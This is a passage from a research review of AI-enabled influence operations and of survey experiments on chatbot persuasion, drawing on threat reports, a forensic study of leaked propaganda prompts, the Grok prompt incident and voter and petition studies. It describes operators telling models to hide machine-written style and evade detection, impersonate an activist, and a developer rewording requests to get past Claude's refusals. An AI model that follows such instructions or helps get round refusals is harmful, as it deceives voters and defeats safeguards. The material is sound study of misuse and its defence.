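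OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian operation called Dark Clark and an Iranian one called Bogus Bylines. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category Five. The operators targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They ran a supposed research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they worked for a Russian group. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that the operators impersonated officials, planted false stories in real news outlets and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

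ChatGPT seems to have contributed little to the persuasion. The operators mainly used it to write reports to an unidentified superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Most of Dark Clark's reach therefore probably came from its staff, its events and the news outlets it deceived. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) points out that the operators' reports provide information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The reports are less reliable as evidence of success, because people have a reason to exaggerate to their boss. The successes that Bot Mutiny and Lautman describe are events and placed stories, which an operator can count without measuring anyone's beliefs.

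AI had a more direct role in Bogus Bylines. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real media outlets published under the names of fake journalists. This count doesn't show how many people read the articles or changed their minds because of them.

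Two other operations that OpenAI disrupted had less reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* says the operators had ChatGPT write posts against Ukraine and Western governments, and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. That instruction is good evidence that they meant to deceive. Most of the posts got few views, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three. The institute disputed press reports about it. The second operation was a Chinese campaign on X that targeted OpenAI itself. OpenAI placed it in Category One because most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement.

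### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes nine influence operations that used the company's model, Claude. It is the most detailed public account of what such operators ask a language model to do.

| Operator | What Claude did | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking organiser in the Central African Republic, linked to the Wagner network | Wrote scripts and posts for a radio station, and contracts for its staff | Category Four |
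| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote stories for about 70 fake news sites | Category Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | Built a platform for about 1,000 fake accounts, aimed at Malaysian voters | Category Two |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Translated, wrote and edited articles and broadcast captions | No category; one matching post had about 2,000 views |
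| Staff of three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Planned campaigns, wrote manuals and disguised official material | Category Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news in favour of the Awami League party | Category Three |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist in live conversations and wrote posts | Category Two |
| One marketer in Kenya | Wrote tweets that posed as the views of ordinary citizens | Category One |
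| One person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote testimony for the UN and profiled politicians and journalists | Category Three |

The prompts show the operators' intentions unusually clearly. The organiser in the Central African Republic told Claude to put pro-Russian and anti-French points into stories and to avoid formatting that would make them look machine-written. The operator in Bangladesh named a program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The Emirati operation kept a standing file that told Claude in hundreds of sessions that its mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide.

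LKM's motives were more commercial. Its network rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and Anthropic concluded that the network's politics depended on who was paying, though it could not confirm who the customers were. In Kenya, the marketer used one template both to praise a minister and to advertise retail brands. In such cases the operator means to persuade people but may not care what they end up believing.

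Much of the work made propaganda cheaper to produce. The program in Bangladesh produced 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts each time it ran. Its operator generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 runs. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or about 127 per site. Operators also used Claude for office work. The Iranian operators used it for planning documents that would otherwise have required a staffed office, and the organiser in the Central African Republic used it to score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

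Operations that produced a lot of content rarely reached a large audience. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, and the operations with the widest genuine reach used state media that already had an audience. However, Anthropic stopped some operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach doesn't show that they would have failed. The company also can't see what happens to text after it leaves Claude, and it chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they may not be typical.

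The MEK-linked operation came closest to the chatbots that researchers test in persuasion experiments. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, imitate his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. They also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Claude's long-term memory files contained banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. Anthropic does not report that the operators recorded which replies changed someone's mind.

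Claude's refusals sometimes limited what the operators could do. Claude would not name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces, so the organiser in the Central African Republic switched to anonymous sources. When Claude refused requests from the Malaysian platform's developer, the developer negotiated milder wording and kept building much the same platform.

### Recovering the instructions from published articles

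An AI company can read an operator's prompts only if the operator uses its service. When operators run an open model on their own computers, investigators have to start from what the operators publish. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets. The sites belonged to CopyCop, a network that spread material for the pro-Russian campaign Storm-1516. The paper compares these articles with 2,385 written by journalists at a mainstream French press group.

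They first had a language model search the articles for instructions and comments that the operators had failed to delete. It flagged 238 articles, about 9 per cent of the total, spread over 50 of the 84 sites:

- In 115 articles, the model that wrote the text had commented on its own work, for example by noting that the original article did not mention the French president, Emmanuel Macron.
- In 81, it had adopted a role, usually that of an expert with more than 30 years' experience.
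- In 42, English words had appeared in the French text.

The comments are the most convincing evidence. Some of the English could have come from elsewhere. One example, an invitation to subscribe to posts by email, looks like standard text from blogging software. The researchers did not check the flagged articles against human judgements, so they treat the counts as approximate.

One article still contained a ten-point checklist of the model's progress. The instructions were to extract an existing article, rewrite it in French with different wording but the same substance, and leave out any mention of other media. The model also had to condemn Macron, the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, mention French economic problems if the source did, speak well of Vladimir Putin and add no new people. Although the source article was about Jeffrey Epstein, the American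 sex offender, the checklist recorded that the model had added the condemnations and described Putin favourably.

Icard and colleagues then looked for signs of the same instructions in the rest of the articles.

| Instruction | What the researchers measured | Mainstream articles | CopyCop articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword an existing article | Share of articles with over half their sentences in common with another | 2.5% | Nearly 10% |
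| Don't mention other media | Average share of sentences containing a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Condemn named leaders | Objectivity score, based on names and other factual markers | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The repeated text fits a process in which a model repeatedly rewrites the same sources. The other differences also fit the checklist, but less closely, because an article can quote a witness without mentioning another news outlet. The comparison also mixes differences in authorship and purpose, since it sets journalism written by people against propaganda written by machines. The checklist shows what the operators wanted from one article, and the comments in other articles make it likely that they used similar instructions widely.

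To identify the model, the researchers used a method called RAIDAR, which relies on the idea that a language model makes fewer changes when it rewrites machine-written text than when it rewrites a person's. They asked seven models to rewrite articles from both sets and calculated how similar each rewrite was to the original:

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed ÷ length of the longer text)

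If turning a 2,000-character article into its rewrite takes 600 edits, the similarity is 1 − 600 ÷ 2,000 = 0.7. Insikt Group, a threat research team, had named three models from Meta's Llama 3 family as the likely sources, and all three changed the CopyCop articles less than the mainstream ones. Two models from the Mistral family, which nobody had suspected, did the same, and the difference was largest for the model called Mistral. Of the other two models, one changed the CopyCop articles more and the other showed no significant difference. The test therefore supports Insikt Group's view but cannot single out Llama as the source.

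Two of the three suspected Llama models had been retrained to stop refusing requests. If CopyCop's operators used them, no AI company could have read their prompts or closed their accounts. Icard and colleagues did not measure how many people read the articles, and the leaked instructions contain no sign that the operators tested the articles' effect on readers.

### A change to an assistant already in use

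All these operators had to find an audience, but a company that changes the instructions of a popular chatbot already has one. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies on X, including replies to people who had asked about unrelated topics.

xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised modification to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to the company, this violated its internal policies. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

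xAI's statement is strong evidence that an instruction caused the replies, because the company could see the prompt and had little reason to invent such an embarrassing explanation. It is weaker evidence about intent, because xAI did not name the person who changed the prompt or explain what they had hoped to achieve. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone senior approved of the change. The company also did not report how many users saw the remarks or whether their beliefs changed. The instruction was as obvious as Kokotajlo said, because it produced answers unrelated to people's questions.

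### Instructed or trained?

The next table sorts the main cases by how far they got and by what the operator is known to have counted or tracked.

| Case | Status | Type of tool | What the operator tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy | Sales claims, with some alleged campaigns | Unclear | Accounts and online sentiment |
| US Special Operations Command | Plan to buy | Undecided | Nothing yet |
| PRISONBREAK | Deployed | Instructed | Unknown |
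| Dark Clark | Deployed | Mostly office work | Events and placed stories |
| Bogus Bylines | Deployed | Instructed | Unknown |
| Nine operations using Claude | Deployed, or stopped early | Instructed | In one case, likes and views |
| CopyCop | Deployed | Instructed | Unknown |
| Grok | Deployed | Instructed | Unknown |

None of the deployed systems is known to have been optimised using measurements of belief change. CopyCop may have used models with extra training, but that training removed refusals and did not reward persuasion, so the models still count as instructed tools. The Malaysian platform came closest to having a feedback signal, because its dashboards tracked likes and views for each politician it promoted. But the operator could also set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister, so a system trained on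 those numbers would mostly have learned from the activity of its own fake accounts.

So far, AI has mainly made propaganda cheaper to produce, translate and manage. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes the same mixture of tasks in an operation that used invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas. Its operators asked ChatGPT to write posts, polish their work reports, tidy spreadsheet data and write code to log in to several platforms automatically.

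However, an AI company could easily miss a tool trained to persuade. If a campaign asked Claude for twenty posts and kept the ones that changed the most minds in a survey, Anthropic would see only the request.

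## What survey experiments show about AI and people's views

A campaign that tests twenty posts in a survey and keeps the most persuasive ones is using roughly the same method as researchers who study AI persuasion. Both measure changes in belief, and the public evidence on real influence operations includes almost no such measurements.

### How the usual experiment works

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, used the standard design with 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election:

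1. First answer: participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and estimated how likely they were to vote.
2. Random assignment: chance decided whether each person would talk to a model arguing for Harris or for Trump, and whether they would discuss policy or the candidates' personal qualities. Participants chose the policy or quality that mattered most to them.
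3. Conversation: the participant and the model exchanged three rounds of messages. The model had the participant's first answers, and instructions to be respectful and stick to facts.
4. Second answer: participants answered the same questions again.
5. Follow-up: an average of 41 days later, 84 per cent of them answered once more.

This design estimates the average effect of a conversation on people who have agreed to join a study. The effect on a whole electorate also depends on how many people would start such a conversation. If the conversation moves people by 4 points but only one voter in 50 starts one, average opinion moves by 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08 points.

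The people who would start a conversation with an AI may also be unusual. In the review file that *Nature* published for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers told referees that the effects were larger among people who trusted AI and smaller among people who were heavily involved in politics.

Nobody in the US experiment had a neutral conversation, so there are two ways to calculate a chatbot's effect. One compares people's answers before and after talking to it. The other compares their later answers with those of people who talked to the opposing chatbot. The table shows both estimates of the effect on the share of participants who said they would vote for a candidate, in percentage points. The last row comes from a similar experiment in Canada.

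| Chatbot argued for | Change from before to after | Difference from the opposing chatbot's group |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| Trump | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | +7.2 | +9.8 |

The last column compares randomly assigned groups, but it adds together the effects of two chatbots that push people in opposite directions. The middle column isolates one chatbot's effect, but only if people's answers would have stayed the same without the conversation. Comparing that chatbot's group with a randomly assigned control group that talks about something neutral solves both problems.

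### Candidates and a ballot measure

In conversations about policy, the chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him, according to Cornell University's account of the study, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). The effects were much larger before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), where chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points.

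In the week before the 2024 election, the researchers also had 501 people in Massachusetts discuss a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report effects of more than 10 points. Voters had probably heard much less about psychedelics than about Trump, so a few new arguments could make more difference.

This may also help explain why the effects were smaller in the US presidential race than in Canada and Poland, but the experiments differed in another way. The American chatbots also had to try to make their own side's supporters more likely to vote and the other side's less likely. Vargiu and Nai, who also refereed the paper, pointed out that this could produce a mixed message, because a chatbot might tell a Harris supporter why Trump was better while discouraging her from voting at all. The researchers agreed that this might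 have weakened the US effects. By then, they had run the Canadian experiment without the instruction to discourage the other side's supporters from voting.

The attempt to discourage people from voting had no detectable effect. The pro-Trump chatbot increased Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris chatbot increased Harris supporters' by 2.4 points. There was little room for larger increases, because the median participant had already given a 100 per cent chance of voting.

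#### When the chatbot could not use facts

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots to persuade without facts or evidence. This significantly reduced their effect on people's preferences between the candidates. Their effect on voting intentions fell by a statistically significant amount only for Poilievre, not for his rival Mark Carney or either candidate in Poland. The ordinary chatbot arguing for Poilievre raised his share of the vote by 7.2 percentage points, while the one told not to use facts raised it by 2.5.

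One referee doubted that the experiment had isolated the role of facts, because the chatbot's instructions also prohibited rationality and critical thinking. The referee called this "extremely lobotomizing". The researchers responded by publishing examples, including one in which the chatbot compared Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. They also showed that chatbots given these instructions anticipated fewer objections and did less to make people think a question through. The comparison therefore shows that evidence-based argument as a whole works better than metaphors and stories, but not how much of the difference comes from facts.

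In Poland, telling chatbots not to personalise their arguments made no detectable difference to how persuasive they were, and neither did leaving out advice on how to persuade. Without that advice, the models still argued politely and used plenty of facts. An operator may therefore need to do little more than tell the model which side to argue for.

The chatbots' claims were not always accurate, and in all three countries, those arguing for the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. The researchers found no sign that inaccuracy made the chatbots more persuasive. The chatbot for Trump was less accurate than the one for Harris and, if anything, less persuasive. Their measure of accuracy covers more than outright falsehood. For example, one argument credited Trump's tax reforms with producing strong growth, and Perplexity, the AI search service that checked the claims, marked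 it down for ignoring growth that had begun under Barack Obama.

Another referee worried that the researchers had run so many statistical tests that some positive results could be flukes. The researchers added a correction for this, and the main findings remained statistically significant. One comparison between strong supporters and strong opponents of the psychedelics measure was no longer significant, so they deleted the sentence that interpreted it.

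### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Waldron reports that the 3.9-point effect was about four times as large as the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 US elections. That would make the 1.5-point effect only about one and a half times as large as the advertisements' effect. The researchers were more cautious in their replies to the referees, writing that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US presidential race. These comparisons are weak because the chatbots and the advertisements reached different people in different years.

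Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign videos more directly. They tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, the first in August 2025. On one issue, they randomly assigned participants to talk to a chatbot, watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or watch a nonpolitical video. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of participants who supported the chatbot's position, averaged across four models.

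| Position | Chatbots | Advertisement | Source of the advertisement figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| For in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants | +20.3 | +13.5 | Random assignment in the same experiment |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | +13.6 | +5.9 | An earlier experiment, adjusted |

The immigration result is good evidence that these four chatbots were more persuasive than this particular advertisement. The minimum wage result is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the advertisement on that issue with a blank page. Chen and colleagues moved the people who should have seen it into the placebo group and used an estimate of the advertisement's effect from their earlier research. That estimate was 9.7 points, but it fell to 5.9 when they reweighted it to match the new participants. The chatbots' lead is therefore 7.7 points with the adjustment and 3.9 without it.

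These effects look larger than those in the presidential experiments partly because Chen and colleagues counted anyone who agreed with the position at all as a supporter, so a person who moved only from indifference to mild agreement counted as a new supporter.

The chatbots also had more time. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, which would take most people more than two minutes to read, and the participant also had to type replies. A fairer test might compare a conversation with several advertisements or a longer video. The cost of getting someone's attention also matters to a campaign, because an advertisement can reach people who are waiting to watch something else, while a chatbot can persuade only people who talk to it.

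The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models but had no advertisement for comparison. Participants either talked to a chatbot that opposed their existing view or had no political conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the largest share to its side (18.7 percentage points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). These results can't show whether newer models are more persuasive than older ones, because the first experiment also included people who already agreed with the chatbot.

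Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction to use facts and evidence, which had worked best in the British study of 19 models, but it gave no overall advantage. It seemed to help Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. This need not contradict the experiments in Canada and Poland. Chatbots use facts without being asked to, so removing the facts could make them less persuasive even if asking for more did not help.

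Chen and colleagues then looked for features shared by the more persuasive conversations. People changed their minds more when the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, and less when it rebutted them directly. The number of sources and statistics made almost no difference. This doesn't prove that a call to action persuades anyone, since a chatbot may be more likely to propose one when the person already seems to be changing their mind.

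### Conspiracy theories, misconceptions and warnings about bias

Some of the largest effects come from conversations that try to correct a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence tailored to what they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, which would take someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale down to 64.

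Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to reduce belief in conspiracy theories had used evidence that was too weak or too general. People had often assumed instead that these theories meet psychological needs that evidence can't address. Later work supports Costello and colleagues. In an experiment described in the review file for the voter study, GPT-4 failed to reduce conspiracy beliefs when it could not use evidence. In another, reported by Waldron, the arguments still worked when people thought they came from a human expert, so the effect does not seem to depend on special trust in machines.

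A chatbot that debunks conspiracy theories has most of the evidence on its side, an advantage that a propagandist may lack. Its success is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model would persuade people of a false claim.

People in these studies also had no particular reason to distrust the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people are given one. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before discussing the belief with ChatGPT for three rounds, some participants saw a blank screen, some read a general warning that AI can be biased, and others read that ChatGPT had learned from material that favoured the opposing party. The strongest warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive,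 Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

| Before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 |
| Mild warning of bias toward the other party | 0.93 |
| Strong warning of bias toward the other party | 0.86 |

The strong warning reduced persuasion from 1.20 to 0.86, or by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent). It also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. People who saw the warning stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more than the others.

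The fall of 1.20 points is harder to interpret because everybody in the study had the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people whose first answer showed at least moderate agreement with the misconception, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If that accounted for 0.30 points, the conversation's real effect would be 0.90, and the strong warning would have removed 0.34 ÷ 0.90, or 38 per cent, of it. The warning may therefore have removed a larger share of the effect than the published percentage suggests. The comparison between warnings is sound either way because they were assigned at random.

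In the presidential experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, even though it had instructions to argue for one candidate. A party could not honestly introduce its own chatbot this way, and its opponents would quickly point out the bias. The party's chatbot would therefore probably have smaller effects, although most of the persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study remained even with the strongest warning.

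### From opinions to actions

Changing an answer on a survey takes little effort, so it may not lead to a changed vote or a donation. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured what people did as well as what they thought. Their two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both.

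Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The treatment group discussed their petitions for an average of seven minutes with a leading commercial model, which was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

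Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign the petition. Those who said yes had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who finished. The table shows how much the conversations changed petition signing and other actions.

| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
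|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directing a donation to the organisation instead of an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of the participant's own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | Not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money, out of 100 | +2.3 | Not measured |

The first experiment produced about one extra signature for every eight conversations, and the second produced about one for every five. The experiments used different models, instructions and petitions, so the increase does not show that AI became more persuasive in those six months.

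The effects on money and effort were smaller. Participants gave an average of 8p more from bonuses that ranged from 50p to £4. The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty. Signing takes a minute, and a person can unsubscribe from the emails later, so even the effect on signatures is weak evidence that a chatbot could get someone to change a long-standing habit or join a protest.

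The control group did not discuss the petition with anyone, so the effect includes everything that comes from spending seven minutes on a cause, such as learning that it exists, as well as anything specific to the model's arguments. A leaflet or a conversation with a volunteer might have part of the same effect. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that the effects in their own study were comparable and often larger. But those earlier experiments varied widely, and none was run alongside the chatbot experiments.

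#### Do the same chatbots change minds and behaviour?

If the chatbots that change opinions most are also the best at getting people to act, researchers can learn about behaviour from surveys alone. Hackenburg and colleagues tested for this link by comparing different versions of their chatbot. The first experiment had 15 versions (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), and the second had eight, one for each persuasion strategy. They calculated each version's effect on support for the petition and on whether people signed it.

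The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. Neither differs detectably from zero. But each version contributes only one point to the calculation, so the correlations rest on 15 points and eight points, despite the thousands of participants. The standard approximation gives these 95 per cent ranges:

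| Experiment | Versions compared | Correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Second | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

Both ranges include fairly strong relationships, and the second includes almost any relationship. Each point is also an estimate with its own error, which tends to push a correlation toward zero. The strategies in the second experiment also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. Researchers have therefore not found a link, but these correlations don't rule one out.

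These results are also about versions of a chatbot, not individual people. Someone who comes to support a petition might well be more likely to sign it, even if the version that wins the most support does not collect the most signatures.

Comparing the strategies directly, with about 1,000 people in each, gives better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for the petition, but it was the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, adding 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model choose from all the other strategies added 23.7. In both experiments, versions that taught people more, by their own account, changed attitudes more but did not gather more signatures.

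Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the difference is between persuading people and mobilising them. Attitudes changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased most among people who already did. A campaign can therefore get more people to act without changing their minds, and a study that measures only opinions would not detect this effect. This also gives some support to Barnes's concern that a model trained on people's stated opinions might not affect what they do.

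### How far to trust the answers

#### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants who work out a study's purpose may adjust their answers to help the researchers, which is called a demand effect. This could occur in these experiments, because a participant who has just read three polite messages in favour of Harris and then sees the same question again can guess that the researchers are looking for a shift towards her.

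Sources differ on what participants in the presidential experiment knew. According to Nature Asia (2025), they were aware the AI would try to persuade them. The methods text in the review file states that the researchers told them the purpose was to see how people and AI interact. The methods text is better evidence of what participants read, but once the conversation began, many probably guessed that the AI was trying to persuade them.

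Comparing two chatbots with equally obvious aims helps to separate persuasion from experimenter demand. In Canada, a chatbot that argued for Poilievre without facts had an effect 4.7 percentage points smaller than the ordinary chatbot, which had the same goal. Even if demand explained the weaker chatbot's entire effect, it probably wouldn't explain all of the difference between the two. It could explain some of it, because people may feel less pressure to agree with a vague argument than with a detailed one.

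The petition study offers another check, because people are less likely to give their real name and email address just to please a researcher than to move a slider. But some may have signed because they thought the researchers expected it. The safest approach is to ask participants again later without mentioning the original study. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. A chatbot posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant about a political issue.

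Talking to a political opponent who agreed with them reduced people's affective polarisation by 5.3 points, compared with talking to someone from their own party who agreed. Talking to someone from their own party who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points. Neither conversation changed people's views on the issue. When Kim and colleagues invited everyone to a seemingly unrelated survey at least four weeks later, almost all the differences had gone. They can't tell how much of the initial reduction was a real change in feeling that wore off and how much was only an effect of the setting.

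#### Paid attention and shallow answers

Most participants in these studies are paid members of online panels. The petition study paid about £12 an hour. Payment keeps people in a conversation they might otherwise abandon after one message, so the experiments probably overstate how much a chatbot would influence the average voter who came across it. The presidential study predicts that getting people to talk to a political chatbot at all will be a major challenge, especially the opponents who respond most.

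Paying participants for their attention does not guarantee that they think carefully. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a typical participant wrote 68 words over seven turns, or about ten words per turn. In the US presidential experiment, participants wrote about 32 words in the first round and only slightly fewer in later rounds, so they seem to have stayed engaged to the end.

A survey answer can also shift when the person's view has barely changed. One referee pointed out that a committed Trump supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded almost nothing. In response, the researchers cited their question about how people would vote if the election were held that day, which does not allow such small shifts. In the US, the effects on that question were about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers could not measure the effect on actual votes because they had told all participants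 the study's purpose before the election, to avoid influencing the result.

#### Dropout

If people who dislike a chatbot's arguments leave before the second question, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it was. In the US experiment, 2,457 people answered the first questions and 2,306 finished, a loss of 6 per cent. The researchers could not see when people left, because their software did not save unfinished conversations. But if none of those who left would have changed their views, an effect of 3.9 points would fall only to 3.7 (3.9 × 2,306 ÷ 2,457).

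Dropout can't explain the petition results either. The first experiment lost 4 per cent of people after random assignment. If the treatment and control groups lost equal shares, the worst case is that everyone missing from the treatment group would have refused to sign and everyone missing from the control group would have signed. The effect would then fall from 12.8 to 0.96 × 12.8 − 4 = 8.3 percentage points. In the second experiment, where 2.9 per cent dropped out, it would fall from 19.7 to 16.2. The absence of people who never join online panels is a more serious problem, and no calculation from the panel's own data can correct for it.

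#### Fading

About 34 per cent of the effect in the US presidential experiment remained after 41 days, close to the 36 to 42 per cent that remained after a month in the British study of 19 models. If the 16 per cent of American participants who did not return had kept none of the effect, the average remaining would be about 29 per cent. People who remembered their earlier answers may also have repeated them to seem consistent, so some of what remained might not be a lasting change in belief.

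A single follow-up survey can't show how quickly an effect faded. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 4 points, and 1.4 points remain after 41 days. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion each day, about 3.3 points would remain after a week. But if most of it disappears overnight and the rest persists, only about 1.4 points would remain by the next morning. A campaign that talked to voters a week before an election would have more than twice as much effect on election day under the first pattern as under the second. Researchers would need to survey people again within days to find out which pattern is right.

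## What happens when people use chatbots in ordinary life

Many people who use chatbots for everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or fixing a spreadsheet, never mention politics to them, whereas participants in survey experiments are paid to have a political conversation. A chatbot's effect on public opinion therefore depends on how many people encounter its arguments as well as on how persuasive those arguments are.

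Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps. A voter first receives a message and then decides whether to accept it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because researchers make sure that everyone in the treatment group receives the message. Outside experiments, a campaign has to pay to deliver its message, and a company that owns a chatbot has to wait for its users to bring up a suitable subject.

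### What it costs to get a voter talking

In two survey experiments, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of people making the same case. In the first, both the chatbot and a teacher's three-minute video raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of the increase remained after five weeks. If 5 in every 100 people reached become lasting supporters, a campaign gains one for every 20 conversations.

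To find out what a conversation costs, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Including about five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68, and each persuaded voter cost 20 times that, or $74. The researchers also tried offering people $1 to chat and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific.

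| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper in this table because the researchers discounted the advertisement's effect but not the chatbots'. People pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a survey that tells them to watch carefully, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain at home. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 per cent, for the advertisement and assumed that the chatbots would keep their whole effect.

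At 14 per cent, the advertisement would persuade 0.7 of every 100 viewers, and each persuaded voter would cost about $7. Applying the same discount to the chatbots would raise their cost to between $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, because the people who came from Meta were less willing to engage than the paid survey participants. The published version of the paper gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

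A chatbot's limited reach is a more solid obstacle. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If a campaign showed that advertisement to 130 million American adults and got the same response, it would gain about 57,000 lasting supporters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, enough to gain 5,500 lasting supporters.

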